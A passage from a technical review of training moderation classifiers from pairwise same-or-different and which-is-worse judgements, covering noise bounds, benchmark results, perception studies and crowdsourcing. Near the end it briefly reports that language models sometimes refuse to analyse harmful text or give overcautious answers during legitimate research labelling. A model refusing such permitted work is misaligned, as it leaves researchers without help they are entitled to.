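| 35% | 45.5% | 11 times | 123 times |

Silent labelling also wastes information. An annotator who has mentally labelled both posts could record the two labels, and the developer could multiply them to get the pair answer. The developer can't recover the two labels from the pair answer alone. In the example with 15% wrong labels, the bound on the pointwise error is 3.1% with 100,000 pair answers and 3.0% with the 200,000 labels behind them, and the labels also identify which class is harmful. With 30% wrong labels, the bounds are 10.4% and 5.3%.

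Pair answers can therefore help only if people have a more accurate way to reach them than labelling each post. For example, an annotator might recognise that two posts make the same kind of threat without being sure where the policy puts such threats. If labels are wrong 15% of the time, direct comparisons would have to be wrong clearly less than 25.5% of the time. Whether people manage this has to be measured, because it can't be derived from the noise models.

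Results for many classes can give too favourable an impression. *Class2Simi* (2020) converts noisy class labels into pair answers and proves that this lowers the error rate when there are at least eight equally common classes. With ten such classes and 15% of labels wrong at random, only 5.5% of the pair answers are wrong, because most pairs are "different" and usually remain so when one label is wrong. Among pairs that truly belong to the same class, 27.5% of the answers are wrong. With two classes, a single wrong label always changes the pair answer, so conversion raises the error rate whenever the noisy labels are better than guesses.

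### When the annotator's line differs from the policy's

The calculations so far treat mistakes as random. Suppose instead that the forum's policy allows friendly teasing, but an annotator always counts it as insulting. If 10% of posts are friendly teasing, the annotator's answer departs from the policy whenever exactly one post in a pair is friendly teasing, which happens in 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of pairs.

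If 18% of answers were wrong at random, 2.4 times as many pairs would restore the guarantee. More pairs don't help here, because the annotator's answers are exactly the products of the labels that the annotator would give, so they satisfy the theorem's assumptions for the annotator's line rather than the policy's. A classifier trained on them approaches the annotator's line, which has a pointwise error of 10% under the policy. In the example with 100,000 pairs, the classifier is within 1.5% of that line, so its error under the policy could be between 8.5% and 11.5%, compared with 11% for flagging nothing on this forum.

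Absolute labels from the same annotator would lead to the same boundary. Asking about pairs avoids the problem only if it changes how the annotator draws the line. Using several annotators won't necessarily help, because if some follow the policy and others the stricter line, training favours whichever line most of them use.

Noise corrections can miss an annotator's disagreement with the policy. Maheshwara and Manwani estimate error rates from the clearest pairs, but those pairs lie far from both the annotator's line and the policy's, so the annotator answers them correctly and the estimated error is close to zero. Dan and colleagues left errors that depend on the item to future work. To find the disagreement, a team needs labels or pair answers from someone who applies the policy correctly, including answers on posts that fall between the two lines.

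Asking more people the same question may not remove errors that those people share. In *Clustering with Noisy Queries*, Mazumdar and Saha (2017) analysed existing same-or-different answers about database records, collected from online workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, and found that a majority vote sometimes increased the number of errors. They therefore assume that repeating a question about a pair returns the same answer, and reduce errors by comparing each item with several others.

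### Recovering labels from a graph of answers

When a team reuses posts, the pairs form a graph, with a dot for each post and a line for each answered pair. If all the answers are correct and the graph is connected, the answers determine every label, except that the two class names could be swapped. The team can start at any post, call it class 1 and follow the lines, changing class at each "different" answer. For n posts this takes n − 1 answers. By contrast, 100,000 pairs with no posts in common form 100,000 separate pieces, and a classifier has to use the posts' features to connect them.

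When some answers are wrong, the number of misclassified posts depends on the shape of the graph. In a chain, one wrong answer puts every later post in the wrong class until another wrong answer reverses the error. If 5% of answers are wrong at random, a post ten steps from the start is in the wrong class with probability 33%. In a star, where annotators compare every post with the same central post, each wrong answer affects only one post, so the probability stays at 5%.

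If the team knows that the central post is harmful, the star's comparisons are equivalent to absolute labels. The answer to "Is this in the same class as that death threat?" is "same" exactly when the new post is harmful, so each answer gives the team one label, as a direct question would. A well-chosen example may help an annotator understand the policy, but a team could also include that example in the instructions for absolute labels.

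Mazumdar and Saha extended the star to noisy answers. For two classes, their method picks a small random set of posts as seeds and asks about every pair of seeds. It uses the answers to identify seeds that belong to the larger class. The method also compares every other post with all the seeds, and adds a post to the larger class if most of its comparisons with those identified seeds are answered "same". The remaining posts form the other class. When harmful posts are rare, the larger class is benign, so the method works even if no seed is harmful.

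If answers are wrong with probability p, this takes on the order of n log n/(1 − 2p)⁴ questions, all of which the team can choose in advance. A slower algorithm reduces the exponent from four to two. Mazumdar and Saha also proved that when p is close to one half, any method needs at least on the order of n/(1 − 2p)² questions. The noise penalty from the excess risk bound therefore also appears here, even though the team can choose its questions freely.

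Small groups are harder to recover when there are more than two classes. A risk category with only one or two posts provides too few comparisons to outweigh a wrong answer, and asking the same question again doesn't help.

All these results assume that errors are independent between pairs. If 10% of answers are independently wrong, comparing a post with five known benign posts gives the wrong majority only 0.9% of the time. But an annotator who misjudges the new post will get all five comparisons wrong, except any where they also misjudge the known post, so five answers would be hardly more reliable than one label.

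Triangles of answers can help to distinguish the two cases. If A and B are the "same" and B and C are the "same", then A and C can't be "different". With independent errors at a rate p, the share of contradictory triangles is

½ − ½(1 − 2p)³,

or 24.4% for p = 10%. A team could solve this for p without any expert labels. An annotator who has settled on a label for every post would produce no contradictions at all, even if many of the labels were wrong. A low rate of contradiction therefore shows consistency, which isn't the same as accuracy.

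### Bounds for a fixed pool of labelled items

Teams that already have labels often build many pairs or larger groups from them. Supervised contrastive learning, a common example, trains a network to turn items into vectors, using groups of one "anchor", another item from the same class, and k "negatives" from other classes. The loss is low when the anchor's vector is closer to the same-class item's vector than to the negatives' vectors. Teams usually train a separate classifier afterwards, so a limit on the contrastive loss doesn't by itself limit pointwise error.

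Nong and Ledent (2025), in *Generalization Analysis for Supervised Contrastive Representation Learning under Non-IID Settings*, bounded the excess contrastive risk when the groups share items from a pool of N. Apart from constants and logarithms, the bound shrinks like 1/√Ñ, where

Ñ = N × min(ρ_min/2, (1 − ρ_max)/k),

and ρ_min and ρ_max are the shares of the rarest and most common classes. For 100,000 posts, a base rate of 5% and one negative per group, Ñ is only 2,500. The reason is that a group with a harmful anchor uses up two harmful posts, and the pool has 5,000 of them, enough for 2,500 groups that don't overlap.

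Generating more groups helps only up to a point. Training on M randomly chosen groups adds a term of order 1/√M to the bound. Going from 10,000 groups to a million reduces 1/√M from 0.01 to 0.001, but 1/√Ñ stays at 0.02. Reuse can still be worthwhile when labels are scarce. In an experiment on handwritten digits, Nong and Ledent recombined the images from 100 separate groups into many overlapping ones. Training on these soon gave better results than training on the original 100.

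Their 2026 paper gives a bound for the same estimator that no longer depends on the share of the rarest class. The new bound is of order √(max(k, R)/N) for R classes, provided that no class has a share above one half. A typical moderation dataset doesn't meet this condition, and with two classes, only an exactly equal split does.

Nong and Ledent also proposed a second estimator, whose bound depends on the collision probability τ, the chance that at least one randomly drawn negative belongs to the anchor's class. For two classes and one negative, 1 − τ is the share of "different" pairs, 2π(1 − π), which is 0.095 at a base rate of 5%. The part of the bound that depends on the network's flexibility contains 1/(1 − τ), or 10.5, and another part contains its square, 111. The corresponding factor in the 2025 bound is √40, or 6.3. The newer estimator is better suited to problems with many small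 classes, where collisions are rare, than to separating a few harmful posts from a large benign majority.

The bound for random pairs does not depend on the rarest class in this way, because the two methods measure different errors. With two classes, every contrastive group contains at least one harmful post, whereas at a base rate of 5% about 90% of random pairs contain none. A classifier can therefore have a low pair error even if it classifies harmful posts badly, but those mistakes would affect its contrastive loss in every group.

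## Benchmark experiments with simulated pair answers

Researchers usually test these methods on simulated pair answers rather than answers collected from people. They draw random pairs of items from a labelled dataset and record "same" if the two labels match and "different" if they don't. They then hide the labels, train the classifier on the recorded answers, and measure its error on held-out labelled items.

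This design guarantees that the pairs meet the theorem's assumptions, so it is a good way to test whether the algorithm finds a useful boundary, how fast its error falls as pairs accumulate, and how much the base rate matters. Experimenters can also flip a chosen share of the answers to measure how mistakes affect a method. But the design can't test annotators. Simulated answers take no time and don't depend on the question's wording, and simulated mistakes fall on pairs at random, whereas people probably make most of theirs on borderline cases.

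### CIPS on ten datasets

*Pairwise Supervision Can Provably Elicit a Decision Boundary* compares CIPS with several other methods on ten public datasets. Bao and his co-authors trained linear classifiers on 100, 500 or 1,000 random pairs, tested them on 1,000 labelled items, and repeated each run 20 times. For comparison, they trained on the true labels, which presumably means two labels for every pair. The table gives the average clustering error, which leaves out class assignment, on four of the datasets.

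| Dataset | Error if every item goes in the larger class | Pairs | CIPS | Unbiased estimator | Ordinary labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phishing | 32% | 100 | 12.7% | 34.6% | 7.6% |
| phishing | 32% | 1,000 | 6.5% | 22.0% | 6.3% |
| adult | 24% | 100 | 39.8% | 30.8% | 21.9% |
| adult | 24% | 1,000 | 17.6% | 20.5% | 15.9% |
| ijcnn1 | 10% | 100 | 16.6% | 10.7% | 9.1% |
| ijcnn1 | 10% | 1,000 | 7.7% | 8.1% | 7.6% |
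| w8a | 3% | 100 | 31.5% | 11.8% | 10.3% |
| w8a | 3% | 1,000 | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.0% |

With 1,000 pairs, CIPS came within one percentage point of ordinary labels on nine of the ten datasets, and within 1.7 points on adult. The bounds allow much larger errors. In the earlier hinge-loss example, the limit on excess error with 1,000 pairs was 38.6 points in the published form and 18.2 points by the exact identity. The results are consistent with these upper limits, but they show that the bounds are poor predictors of typical performance. CIPS also matched m labels with far fewer than the m² pairs that Bao's team had expected from the published rate.

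With 100 pairs, CIPS did worse on three datasets than a program that puts every item in the larger class. Those datasets, adult, ijcnn1 and w8a, have the smallest minority classes. The unbiased estimator beat CIPS on these three and lost to it on the other seven. By 1,000 pairs, the estimator no longer had the lower error on any dataset. These results broadly agree with the bounds, which favoured the estimator when one class is rare and CIPS when the classes are closer in size. On phishing, where 68% of items belong to one class, the estimator's penalty factor is 2.8, and it still misclassified 22% of items after 1,000 pairs.

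Having a proven bound doesn't seem to lower a method's error. Hsu and colleagues' likelihood method, which has no such bound, was within 0.7 points of CIPS on all ten datasets at 1,000 pairs and slightly better on eight of them. Zhang and Yan's method, which does converge in the limit, had errors between 28% and 46%. Its high error on w8a could be due to the more than 45,000 coefficients it has to fit there, but its error was still 28.3% on codrna, which has only eight features.

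The banana dataset clearly shows approximation error. Its two classes have curved shapes that no straight line separates well, so CIPS had an error of 44.4% after 1,000 pairs, and training on ordinary labels did no better, at 45.1%. A clustering method that also used the pair answers but can follow curved shapes had an error of 11.0%.

### When 3% of items are positive

Of the ten datasets, only w8a has really scarce positives, so calling every item negative gives an error of about 3%. CIPS had an error of 31.5% with 100 pairs and 5.6% with 500, so it needed more than 500 pairs to beat that baseline.

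The first of those figures means 315 mistakes among 1,000 test items. Only about 30 of the items are positive, so the classifier must have labelled at least 285 negatives as positive. A likely reason is the shortage of "different" answers. At this base rate, 100 random pairs produce about six of them. Each of the other 94 answers shows only that two items have the same label, and a classifier with 300 weights can match most of these answers while putting both items of many pairs on the wrong side of the boundary.

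The unbiased estimator has some protection against this, because its formula contains the base rate and pulls every item in a "same" pair towards the larger class. Its error at 100 pairs was 11.8%, which was still worse than the 5.5% error of k-means, a standard method that groups items by their features and ignores the answers.

With 1,000 pairs, there are about 58 "different" answers and the error of CIPS drops to 2.6%. In 1,000 test items, that is 26 mistakes, compared with 30 for a classifier that flags nothing. The classifier's correct flags therefore outnumber its false alarms by only four, compared with ten when ordinary labels were used. It might catch four positives with no false alarms, or 20 positives with 16 false alarms. The difference would matter a great deal to a moderation team, but both cases have the same clustering error, and the published results don't separate missed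 positives from false alarms.

### Sample size, base rate and class assignment

Bao's team varied one condition at a time on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The task was to separate even digits from odd ones. As the number of pairs rose from 1,000 to 20,000, the error of CIPS fell steadily.

A second experiment varied the base rate from 1/7 to 6/7 in steps of 1/7, with the number of pairs fixed at 10,000. The base rate affected CIPS less than it affected the unbiased estimator, as the theory predicts. The steps skip one half, where the unbiased estimator fails completely, but they include 3/7, where its penalty factor is already 7. The lowest base rate tested was 1/7, or about 14%, so the experiment doesn't cover classes as rare as the one in w8a.

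A separate experiment tested class assignment on artificial data. The items were numbers drawn from two overlapping bell curves, with 10% of them positive, and the classifier labelled each number by whether it exceeded a threshold. For each of seven thresholds, the experiment applied the sign rule to between 2 and 512 pairs and repeated the trial 10,000 times. The rule assigned the classes incorrectly less often as the number of pairs grew and as the classifier's error moved away from one half. Further runs with other base rates showed that the rule also works better when the classes are less balanced. These results match the Hoeffding bound.

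### Citations in place of answers

One experiment in *Pairwise Supervision* takes its pairs from citations rather than from hidden labels. PubMed-Diabetes is a network of 19,717 research papers about diabetes and the citations between them. Bao's team kept two of its three topics and treated a citation between two papers as the answer "same". For "different", they randomly picked pairs of papers with no citation between them. This gave about 19,000 pairs, half of each kind.

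CIPS scored 86.9%, compared with 94.7% for a classifier trained on 7,889 labelled papers. The caption calls these figures clustering error, but clustering error can't exceed 50%, so they must be accuracies. The error rates are therefore 13.1% and 5.3%. The likelihood method scored 86.6%, and a network trained to place similar papers close together, followed by k-means, scored 85.1%.

These pairs badly violate the theorem's assumptions. About 65% of the labelled papers belong to the larger topic, so two papers picked at random share a topic about 54% of the time, and more than half of the "different" answers are probably wrong. Training could still succeed because papers that cite each other presumably share a topic much more often than random pairs do. The result is encouraging about robustness, but we can't tell from the experiment how much of the nearly eight-point gap comes from wrong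 answers, from non-random pairing, or from using pairs at all. We also can't use it to predict how annotators would answer, because an author who cites a paper isn't judging whether the two papers share a topic.

### Smaller samples with unlabelled items

Shimada and colleagues tested an unbiased estimator on the same ten datasets with even fewer answers (50 or 200 pairs) and 500 unlabelled items. They resampled every dataset to make 70% of items positive, so their w8a results don't show how the estimator performs on rare classes. They estimated the base rate from the answers.

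With 200 pairs and the double hinge loss, the estimator was more accurate than all four clustering methods on every dataset. Its lead over the best of them ranged from 0.4 points on banana to 33.6 on waveform. However, clustering is a weak baseline on some of these datasets. Always choosing the larger class is right about 70% of the time, and the estimator was less accurate than that on five datasets when trained on 50 pairs and on one when trained on 200. In separate runs with 50 to 600 pairs, estimators that used "different" answers were consistently more accurate than the one that used only "same" answers and unlabelled items, as expected from the error bounds.

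The choice of loss mattered as much as the choice of method. On the adult dataset with 50 pairs, accuracy was 77.7% with the double hinge loss and 61.9% with the squared loss. On the codrna dataset with 200 pairs, accuracy was 15 points higher with the squared loss. The comparison with CIPS used only the logistic loss, so it may understate how well the unbiased estimator can perform. On phishing, for instance, Shimada's group reached an error of 13% with 200 pairs, compared with 22% after 1,000 pairs in the CIPS experiments. The unlabelled items and different features may account for part of this difference.

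### Answers that are wrong on purpose

Dan and colleagues first checked how much accuracy a neural network loses when it learns from correct pair answers instead of labels. On six datasets, the drop was at most 2.1 percentage points. The largest gap was on spambase, a set of 4,601 emails, where accuracy was 89.7% with pairs and 91.8% with labels.

Corrupting 30% of the spambase labels made 42% of the pair answers wrong. The corrected loss still gave 85.3% accuracy, compared with 75.7% without the correction. The benefit was much smaller on some other datasets, and at one noise level on magic, a dataset from gamma-ray astronomy, the correction lowered accuracy by one percentage point. Differences of that size mean little here because each figure is an average over only three random splits, and the smallest dataset has only 351 items, so a single test item can change the accuracy on one split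 by more than a point.

Maheshwara and Manwani flipped up to 40% of the answers at random. Besides the results on Adult already described, their experiments covered five other datasets, with these accuracies:

| Dataset | Sigmoid loss, no wrong answers | Sigmoid loss, 20% wrong | Sigmoid loss, 40% wrong | Loss correction, 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 98.9% | 98.5% | 97.7% | 80.2% |
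| Phishing | 94.3% | 93.7% | 90.0% | 82.7% |
| Ionosphere | 98.4% | 98.0% | 91.0% | 80.1% |
| CIFAR-10, aeroplanes and cars | 92.2% | 91.1% | 84.7% | 84.1% |
| w8a | 98.1% | 96.7% | 86.9% | 73.4% |

The sigmoid loss holds up well on most of these. The exception is again w8a. If the two researchers kept the dataset's original mix of classes, a program that flags nothing would score about 97% on it. The classifier beats that score when all the answers are correct, falls just below it when 20% are wrong, and makes more than four times as many mistakes as the program when 40% are wrong. A good explanation is that positives are rare. If 3% of items are positive and 20% of answers are wrong, about four in five of the "different" answers come from pairs that really match.

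The last column shows Maheshwara and Manwani's implementation of the loss correction method from Dan and colleagues. On Adult with 30% of answers wrong, this implementation scored 77.2%, compared with 81.4% in the original experiments. Both groups used the squared loss, but with different networks and training procedures. The four-point gap between two versions of the same method is a reason to distrust small margins between different methods.

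When the error rates for "same" and "different" pairs were unequal, Maheshwara and Manwani's method worked nearly as well with estimated rates as with the true ones. With the sigmoid loss, accuracy changed by less than two points in 19 of 20 combinations of dataset and noise level, and dropped by 4.3 points in the other.

### Two answers for each pair

Tate and colleagues tested whether adding a comparison to each pair's same-or-different answer helps, using eight image datasets that included digits, letters and clothing. They compared their coupled formula with each kind of answer alone and with a weighted average of the two separate estimators, and concluded that the results support the coupled formula. They measured accuracy and AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random positive item higher than a random negative one. AUC is useful here because it doesn't depend on the classifier's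 threshold, which the coupled formula tends to shift towards flagging more. The experiments concern annotators who answer two questions about each pair, so they aren't evidence about same-or-different answers on their own.

### The nearest tests to harmful content

None of these five papers trains a classifier on toxic, abusive or otherwise harmful posts. The closest datasets are phishing (fraudulent versus genuine websites) and spambase (spam versus other email). On spambase, CIPS had an error of 13.8% with 100 pairs, 9.4% with 500 and 8.3% with 1,000. Training on ordinary labels gave 7.8% at the largest size, and the unbiased estimator gave 19.7%.

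A spam filter trained on correct pair answers can therefore come close to one trained on labels. This result may not carry over to moderation. In spambase, 39% of the emails are spam, so nearly half of random pairs are "different", and people disagree about spam much less than they do about insults or threats. A direct test would be to give annotators real posts and a written policy, ask some for labels and others for pair answers, and train a classifier on each set.

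## How people answer same-or-different and which-is-worse questions

In simulations, the experimenter computes each pair's answer as the product of the two items' labels, but people can answer in other ways. Psychologists have studied same-or-different judgements since the 1960s, mostly with sounds and simple images. In their models, a person either sorts each item into a class or judges how far apart the two items seem.

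### Sorting the items or judging the gap

An annotator who sorts decides which class each item belongs to, then answers "same" if the classes match. Those answers are products of two labels, as the theorem requires. An annotator who judges the gap answers "different" if the two items seem further apart than some personal cut-off, without deciding which class either item is in. Psychologists call this rule differencing.

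Suppose that we can place the gardening forum's posts on a scale of severity from 0 to 10, and that the rule against personal insults draws its line at 5. "What a daft place to put a pond" scores 4.5 and is just allowed. "Only a daft person would put a pond there" scores 5.5 and just breaks the rule. "How much lime does clay soil need?" scores 0. An annotator who needs a gap of at least 3 before answering "different" gets both of these pairs wrong:

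| Pair | Gap | Answer by sorting | Answer by differencing |
|---|---|---|---|
| daft place, daft person | 1 | different | same |
| lime question, daft place | 4.5 | same | different |

The annotator has perceived all three posts correctly. The mistakes come from the rule, so more careful reading wouldn't remove them.

Answers reached by differencing also contain no information about where the policy draws its line. Suppose that severity is uniform from 0 to 10 and the policy line is now at 9, so that 10% of posts are harmful. An annotator answers "different" whenever the gap exceeds 4. A classifier with its boundary at 9 disagrees with 32% of these answers, while one with its boundary at 5 disagrees with 18%, the lowest figure for any boundary. Training would therefore tend to produce a classifier that flags half of all posts and has a pointwise error of 40%. If the annotator's cut-off is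 above 5, the classifier that best matches the answers puts every post in one class. Neither outcome depends on the policy line. Real posts cluster at the harmless end of any such scale, which would move the learned boundary, but not towards the policy line.

### Which route people take

In *Deciphering human decision rules in motion discrimination*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2021) showed 54 students pairs of displays of moving dots. The dots moved in the same direction in both displays, or in directions 4° or 8° apart. Each student rated 720 pairs on a six-point scale from "surely same" to "surely different". With the scale split at its midpoint into "same" and "different", students were right 55% of the time at 4° and 74% at 8°.

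Suppose a student sorts each display by a single dividing line and puts a given display on one side with probability a. Two identical displays then land on different sides with probability 2a(1 − a), which is at most one half. The sorting rule therefore predicts that students will call no more than half of identical pairs "different". Yet when the researchers counted all but the most confident "same" ratings as "different", students called more than half of the identical pairs "different". Five further participants answered only "same" or "different" and were told to say "same" only if they were absolutely certain. They called 58% to 70% of the identical pairs "different".

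That test isn't conclusive on its own. A person could sort displays into three classes, one of them "unsure", and answer "different" whenever unsure, whereas someone following the study's sorting rules would answer "same" in that case. But Huang and colleagues also fitted sorting rules to the part of the data where the rate stayed below one half, and rejected them there too. Of the eight rules they considered, the best was differencing with a separate cut-off for each order of the two displays. Even this rule left statistically significant discrepancies, and the group accepts that the students may have used a rule that nobody has described yet.

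They compare their results with an earlier motion experiment, in which the answers of 11 out of 13 observers depended on which display came first. An observer who sorts both displays by the same dividing line wouldn't show that pattern. The observers had practised sorting single displays in the same sessions, so they could easily have kept doing so.

The rule people use also seems to depend on the material. In experiments with pure tones that varied in loudness, differencing explained listeners' answers better, even when the experimenter encouraged them to judge each tone separately. Instructions to judge each item separately therefore don't guarantee that people will. With complex sounds, which listeners apparently recognised by their timbre, sorting explained the answers better. For harmful content, judging the strength of an insult may be like judging loudness, while recognising a fraud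 may be more like recognising an instrument. None of these experiments used text, so we can't infer from them which rule moderators would follow.

### How accurate each kind of question can be

Signal detection theory, the standard account of such tasks, assumes that an item makes a slightly different impression each time someone sees it. The sensitivity d′ is the distance between the average impressions of two kinds of item, in standard deviations of that variation. From d′ we can calculate how often an annotator with no bias towards either answer would be right. The next table assumes that the two kinds of item are equally common, that half of the same-or-different pairs match, and that every "which is worse?" pair contains one item of each kind.

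| d′ | Labelling one item | Same or different, by sorting | Same or different, by differencing | Which is worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 57% | 56% | 76% |
| 2 | 84% | 73% | 68% | 92% |
| 3 | 93% | 88% | 80% | 98% |

Given the same impressions of the items, people are most accurate at saying which is worse and least accurate at saying whether two items match. In this model, the best way to answer the same-or-different question is to label each item and compare the labels. Judging a pair directly therefore can't produce fewer errors, unless seeing the items side by side makes the impressions clearer.

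The form of the question also affects how precisely d′ can be measured. When items are barely distinguishable, with a d′ of about 0.5, single-item questions and forced choices between two items give estimates with less sampling error than same-or-different questions do. Same-or-different questions give less sampling error only when items are very easy to tell apart, with a d′ above 3. A team that piloted same-or-different questions on borderline posts would therefore need more answers to measure how well its annotators distinguish them than if it had used either of the other two forms.

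### Crowd workers and "same species?"

Crowd experiments are closer to annotation work, because their questions concern categories defined in advance. For *Crowdsourced Clustering*, Korlakai Vinayak and Hassibi (2016) collected answers about dogs and birds on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Some workers saw two images and answered questions such as "Do these two birds belong to the same species?" Others saw three images and picked out any that belonged together. The workers received no training and no examples of the classes. *Graph Clustering* (Korlakai Vinayak, 2018) gives the detailed results. The last row of the table follows from the number of images in each class.

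| | 473 dogs of 3 breeds | 342 birds: 5 species plus 50 outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong pair answers, two images at a time | 25.2% of 8,630 | 14.8% of 8,319 |
| Wrong pair answers, three images at a time | 19.7% of 8,644 | 11.0% of 8,600 |
| Average time for two images | 8.4 seconds | 8.3 seconds |
| Average time for three images | 11.7 seconds | 12.1 seconds |
| Wrong answers from always saying "different" | 33% | 14% |

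Workers shown three images at once gave three pair answers in less than one and a half times the time they took to judge a single pair, and they made fewer mistakes. One likely reason is that a worker who groups three images at once can't give contradictory answers. But the three answers depend on one another, so they tighten the bound less than answers for three random pairs would.

Even if mistakes were random, the error rate on dog pairs would roughly quadruple the number of pairs needed for a given guarantee. The results for bird pairs show that mistakes were not random: workers made about as many as someone who always answered "different" would have, but they were concentrated on a few species. Workers answered "same" 66% of the time for one combination, evidently the least tern and the Arctic tern, but under 2% of the time for cardinals and albatrosses. Asking more workers about the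 terns would only have made the majority answer more likely to be wrong.

Neither experiment asked workers to name the breed or species, so we can't tell whether pair answers were more accurate than labels would have been. Korlakai Vinayak and Hassibi assumed that non-experts often can't label such images but can compare them. This is plausible for someone who has never heard of a Norfolk terrier, but less so for moderation, where the only labels are "harmful" and "benign" and every annotator knows both words.

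Chen, Korlakai Vinayak and Hassibi (2023), in *Crowdsourced Clustering via Active Querying*, tried to overcome errors by putting the same question to new workers until a confidence interval showed which answer was in the majority. Their algorithm then used that answer to place the image in a group. For 125 images of 20 bird species, it took about 12 answers per question and 15,160 in total, and the final groups were wrong on 1.7% of pairs. Single answers on all 7,750 pairs were wrong 15.6% of the time. Since about 5% of those pairs matched, always answering "different" would have been wrong about a third as often. Careless workers may explain part of this, because the researchers kept every answer regardless of the worker's accuracy.

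Asking each question a fixed number of times worked less well. The group also collected three answers on each of 5,054 pairs, took the majority, and reports an error rate of 18.4%. If that is the error rate of the majority answers, the workers must have shared many of their mistakes, because independent errors at a rate of 15.6% would have made a majority of three wrong only about 6.5% of the time.

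The dog images were harder still. After 43,572 answers, about 22 per question, 12.5% of pairs were wrong and the algorithm had set aside 134 of the 473 as too difficult. It also split breeds by appearance, putting darker terriers and terriers with pointed ears in separate small groups. Workers who judge overall resemblance instead of breed would produce groups like these.

### Which of two texts is worse

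The closest evidence on harmful text comes from which-is-worse questions. Jigsaw, a Google team that builds moderation tools, ran a competition called *Jigsaw Rate Severity of Toxic Comments*, using about 14,000 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. Expert raters saw two comments at a time and used their own notion of toxicity to mark the more harmful one. The organisers scored each competing model by how often it agreed with the raters.

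Jigsaw describes picking the worse of two comments as much easier than labelling single comments, because each person may have a different threshold for toxicity. It reports much higher agreement when one comment is clearly worse, but gives no figures. It also warns that people often choose at random when neither comment is toxic. This is a serious limitation for a moderation team because, when harm is rare, most random pairs contain two benign posts. The team would have to select pairs that are likely to include something harmful.

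Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues (2023), in *Crowdsourcing Subjective Annotations Using Pairwise Comparisons Reduces Bias and Error*, tested pairwise comparisons against majority votes on single items. They turned the comparisons into scores with the Elo system, which chess organisations use to rate players. Every item starts with the same rating, and each comparison moves points from the loser to the winner, with more points moving when the result is surprising. If a comparison can move at most 20 points, an item rated 400 points above the other gains about 2 points for winning and loses about 18 for losing.

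The test was a simulation with 512 items and 100 raters. Each rater had a personal threshold for calling an item toxic and perceived every item slightly differently. Majority voting used three votes per item. Accuracy was measured with the F1 score, which combines the share of toxic items that a method finds with the share of its positive labels that are correct. When thresholds varied widely, comparisons had a higher F1 score than majority voting for the same number of tasks. This advantage shrank but remained when majority voting used up to 13 raters per item. When most raters marked down items with an irrelevant feature, such as a detail of the author's profile picture, both methods reproduced the bias, but majority voting exaggerated it more.

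Some of the simulated results favour majority voting or show no difference. Comparisons lost their advantage when raters shared nearly the same threshold, and did worse when raters couldn't distinguish items that were moderately far apart. When raters differed only in how they perceived items, or when some answered at random, the two methods were about equal for the same number of tasks, and comparisons did better only with more tasks than the three votes per item used for majority voting.

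The human data don't test the main claim. Narimanzadeh and colleagues took 41 Twitter conversations about climate change and asked workers which of two showed more disagreement. Two people judged each of the 820 possible pairs, giving 1,640 answers. The researchers used these to study how many comparisons a ranking needs, and found that the number grows like N log N for N items instead of like the number of possible pairs. Nobody judged the conversations one at a time, and the researchers measured accuracy against the ranking from all 1,640 answers, so a mistake that most workers shared would have counted as correct.

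Language models can make the comparisons too. In *Advancing Harmful Content Detection in Organizational Research*, Akben and Satko (2025) had a model choose the more harmful of two texts, calculated Elo ratings from its choices, and converted the ratings into scores between 0 and 1. They compared this method with asking the model to label each text directly. One test set had 1,000 workplace emails, including 500 into which the researchers had inserted microaggressions (subtle slights). The other came from a public collection of 24,802 posts with hate speech labels.

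| | Comparisons with Elo ratings | Direct labels from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Microaggressions: share found | 82% | 50% |
| Microaggressions: share of flags that were correct | 82% | 98% |
| Hate speech: accuracy | 86% | 78% |

Comparisons were more accurate overall on both sets, but on the emails they produced more false alarms, while direct labels missed more harmful emails. The figures imply that comparisons led to about 90 false alarms among the 500 harmless emails, and direct labels to about five. At these rates, among 1,000 emails of which 50 were harmful, comparisons would find 41 of the 50 but also flag 171 harmless ones. Direct labels would find 25 and flag about 10 harmless ones, so they would make far fewer mistakes in total. Part of this difference comes from where each method sets its cut-off, and a stricter cut-off on the Elo scores would reduce the false alarms.

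Akben and Satko chose comparisons partly because language models sometimes refuse to analyse harmful text or give overcautious answers, and asking only for "A" or "B" makes this less likely. Human annotators don't have that problem, so some of the gain may be limited to models.

### Why the gain doesn't carry over

Which-is-worse comparisons do well in the simulation because a person's threshold for harm has no effect on them. If someone answers a same-or-different question by sorting each item into a category first, the threshold affects both labels.

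Take the two pond posts again, with severities of 4.5 and 5.5 and a policy line at 5. Three annotators perceive the posts in the same way but draw their own lines at 4, 5 and 6:

| Annotator's line | Daft place (4.5) | Daft person (5.5) | Same or different | Which is worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | harmful | harmful | same | daft person |
| 5 | benign | harmful | different | daft person |
| 6 | benign | benign | same | daft person |
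| Majority | benign | harmful | same | daft person |

All three annotators agree on which post is worse, and a majority labels each post correctly, but a majority gets the same-or-different question wrong. The strict and lenient annotators make opposite mistakes, which cancel out in a vote on labels, but both mistakes lead to the answer "same". Which-is-worse comparisons help most when annotators' thresholds vary, yet here that variation makes same-or-different answers worse than ordinary labels.

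Differencing, or judging the gap in harmfulness between two items, would make the answer independent of where the annotator draws the line between harmful and harmless, as a which-is-worse comparison does. But the answer would also be independent of where the policy draws that line, and each annotator would still have a personal cut-off for how large a gap counts as "different".

### A ranking still needs a cut-off

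Comparisons rank items by severity, but a moderation team still has to decide where in the ranking harm begins. Narimanzadeh and colleagues classified every item with an above-average rating as positive. This suited their simulation, where about half the items were toxic because toxicity was defined as true severity above the population average. On the gardening forum, 110 of 1,000 posts are harmful. Even with a perfect ranking, flagging the top half would wrongly flag 390 posts, an error rate of 39%, compared with 11% for flagging nothing.

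A team that knows the base rate could flag the top 11% instead. Pcomp, the estimator for learning from comparisons, also requires the base rate. A team that doesn't know it needs some absolute labels, but not many. With a perfect ranking and an annotator who applies the policy correctly, the team could have the annotator label the middle post, discard the half that can't contain the boundary, and repeat. This would find the boundary among 1,000 posts with about ten labels. Mistakes in the ranking or the labels would raise that number, and the labels would all be for posts near the boundary, which are the hardest to judge.

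### What "same" means to an annotator

A threat and a fraud script belong to the same class because a policy forbids both. They have different topics, tones and victims, and people would call them the "same" only after judging each of them harmful. The opposite problem arises when a harmless post quotes a harmful one:

| Pair | Answer by resemblance | Correct pair answer |
|---|---|---|
| A threat and a fraud script | different | same |
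| A fraud script and a bank's warning that quotes it | same | different |
| A threat and a news report that quotes it | same | different |

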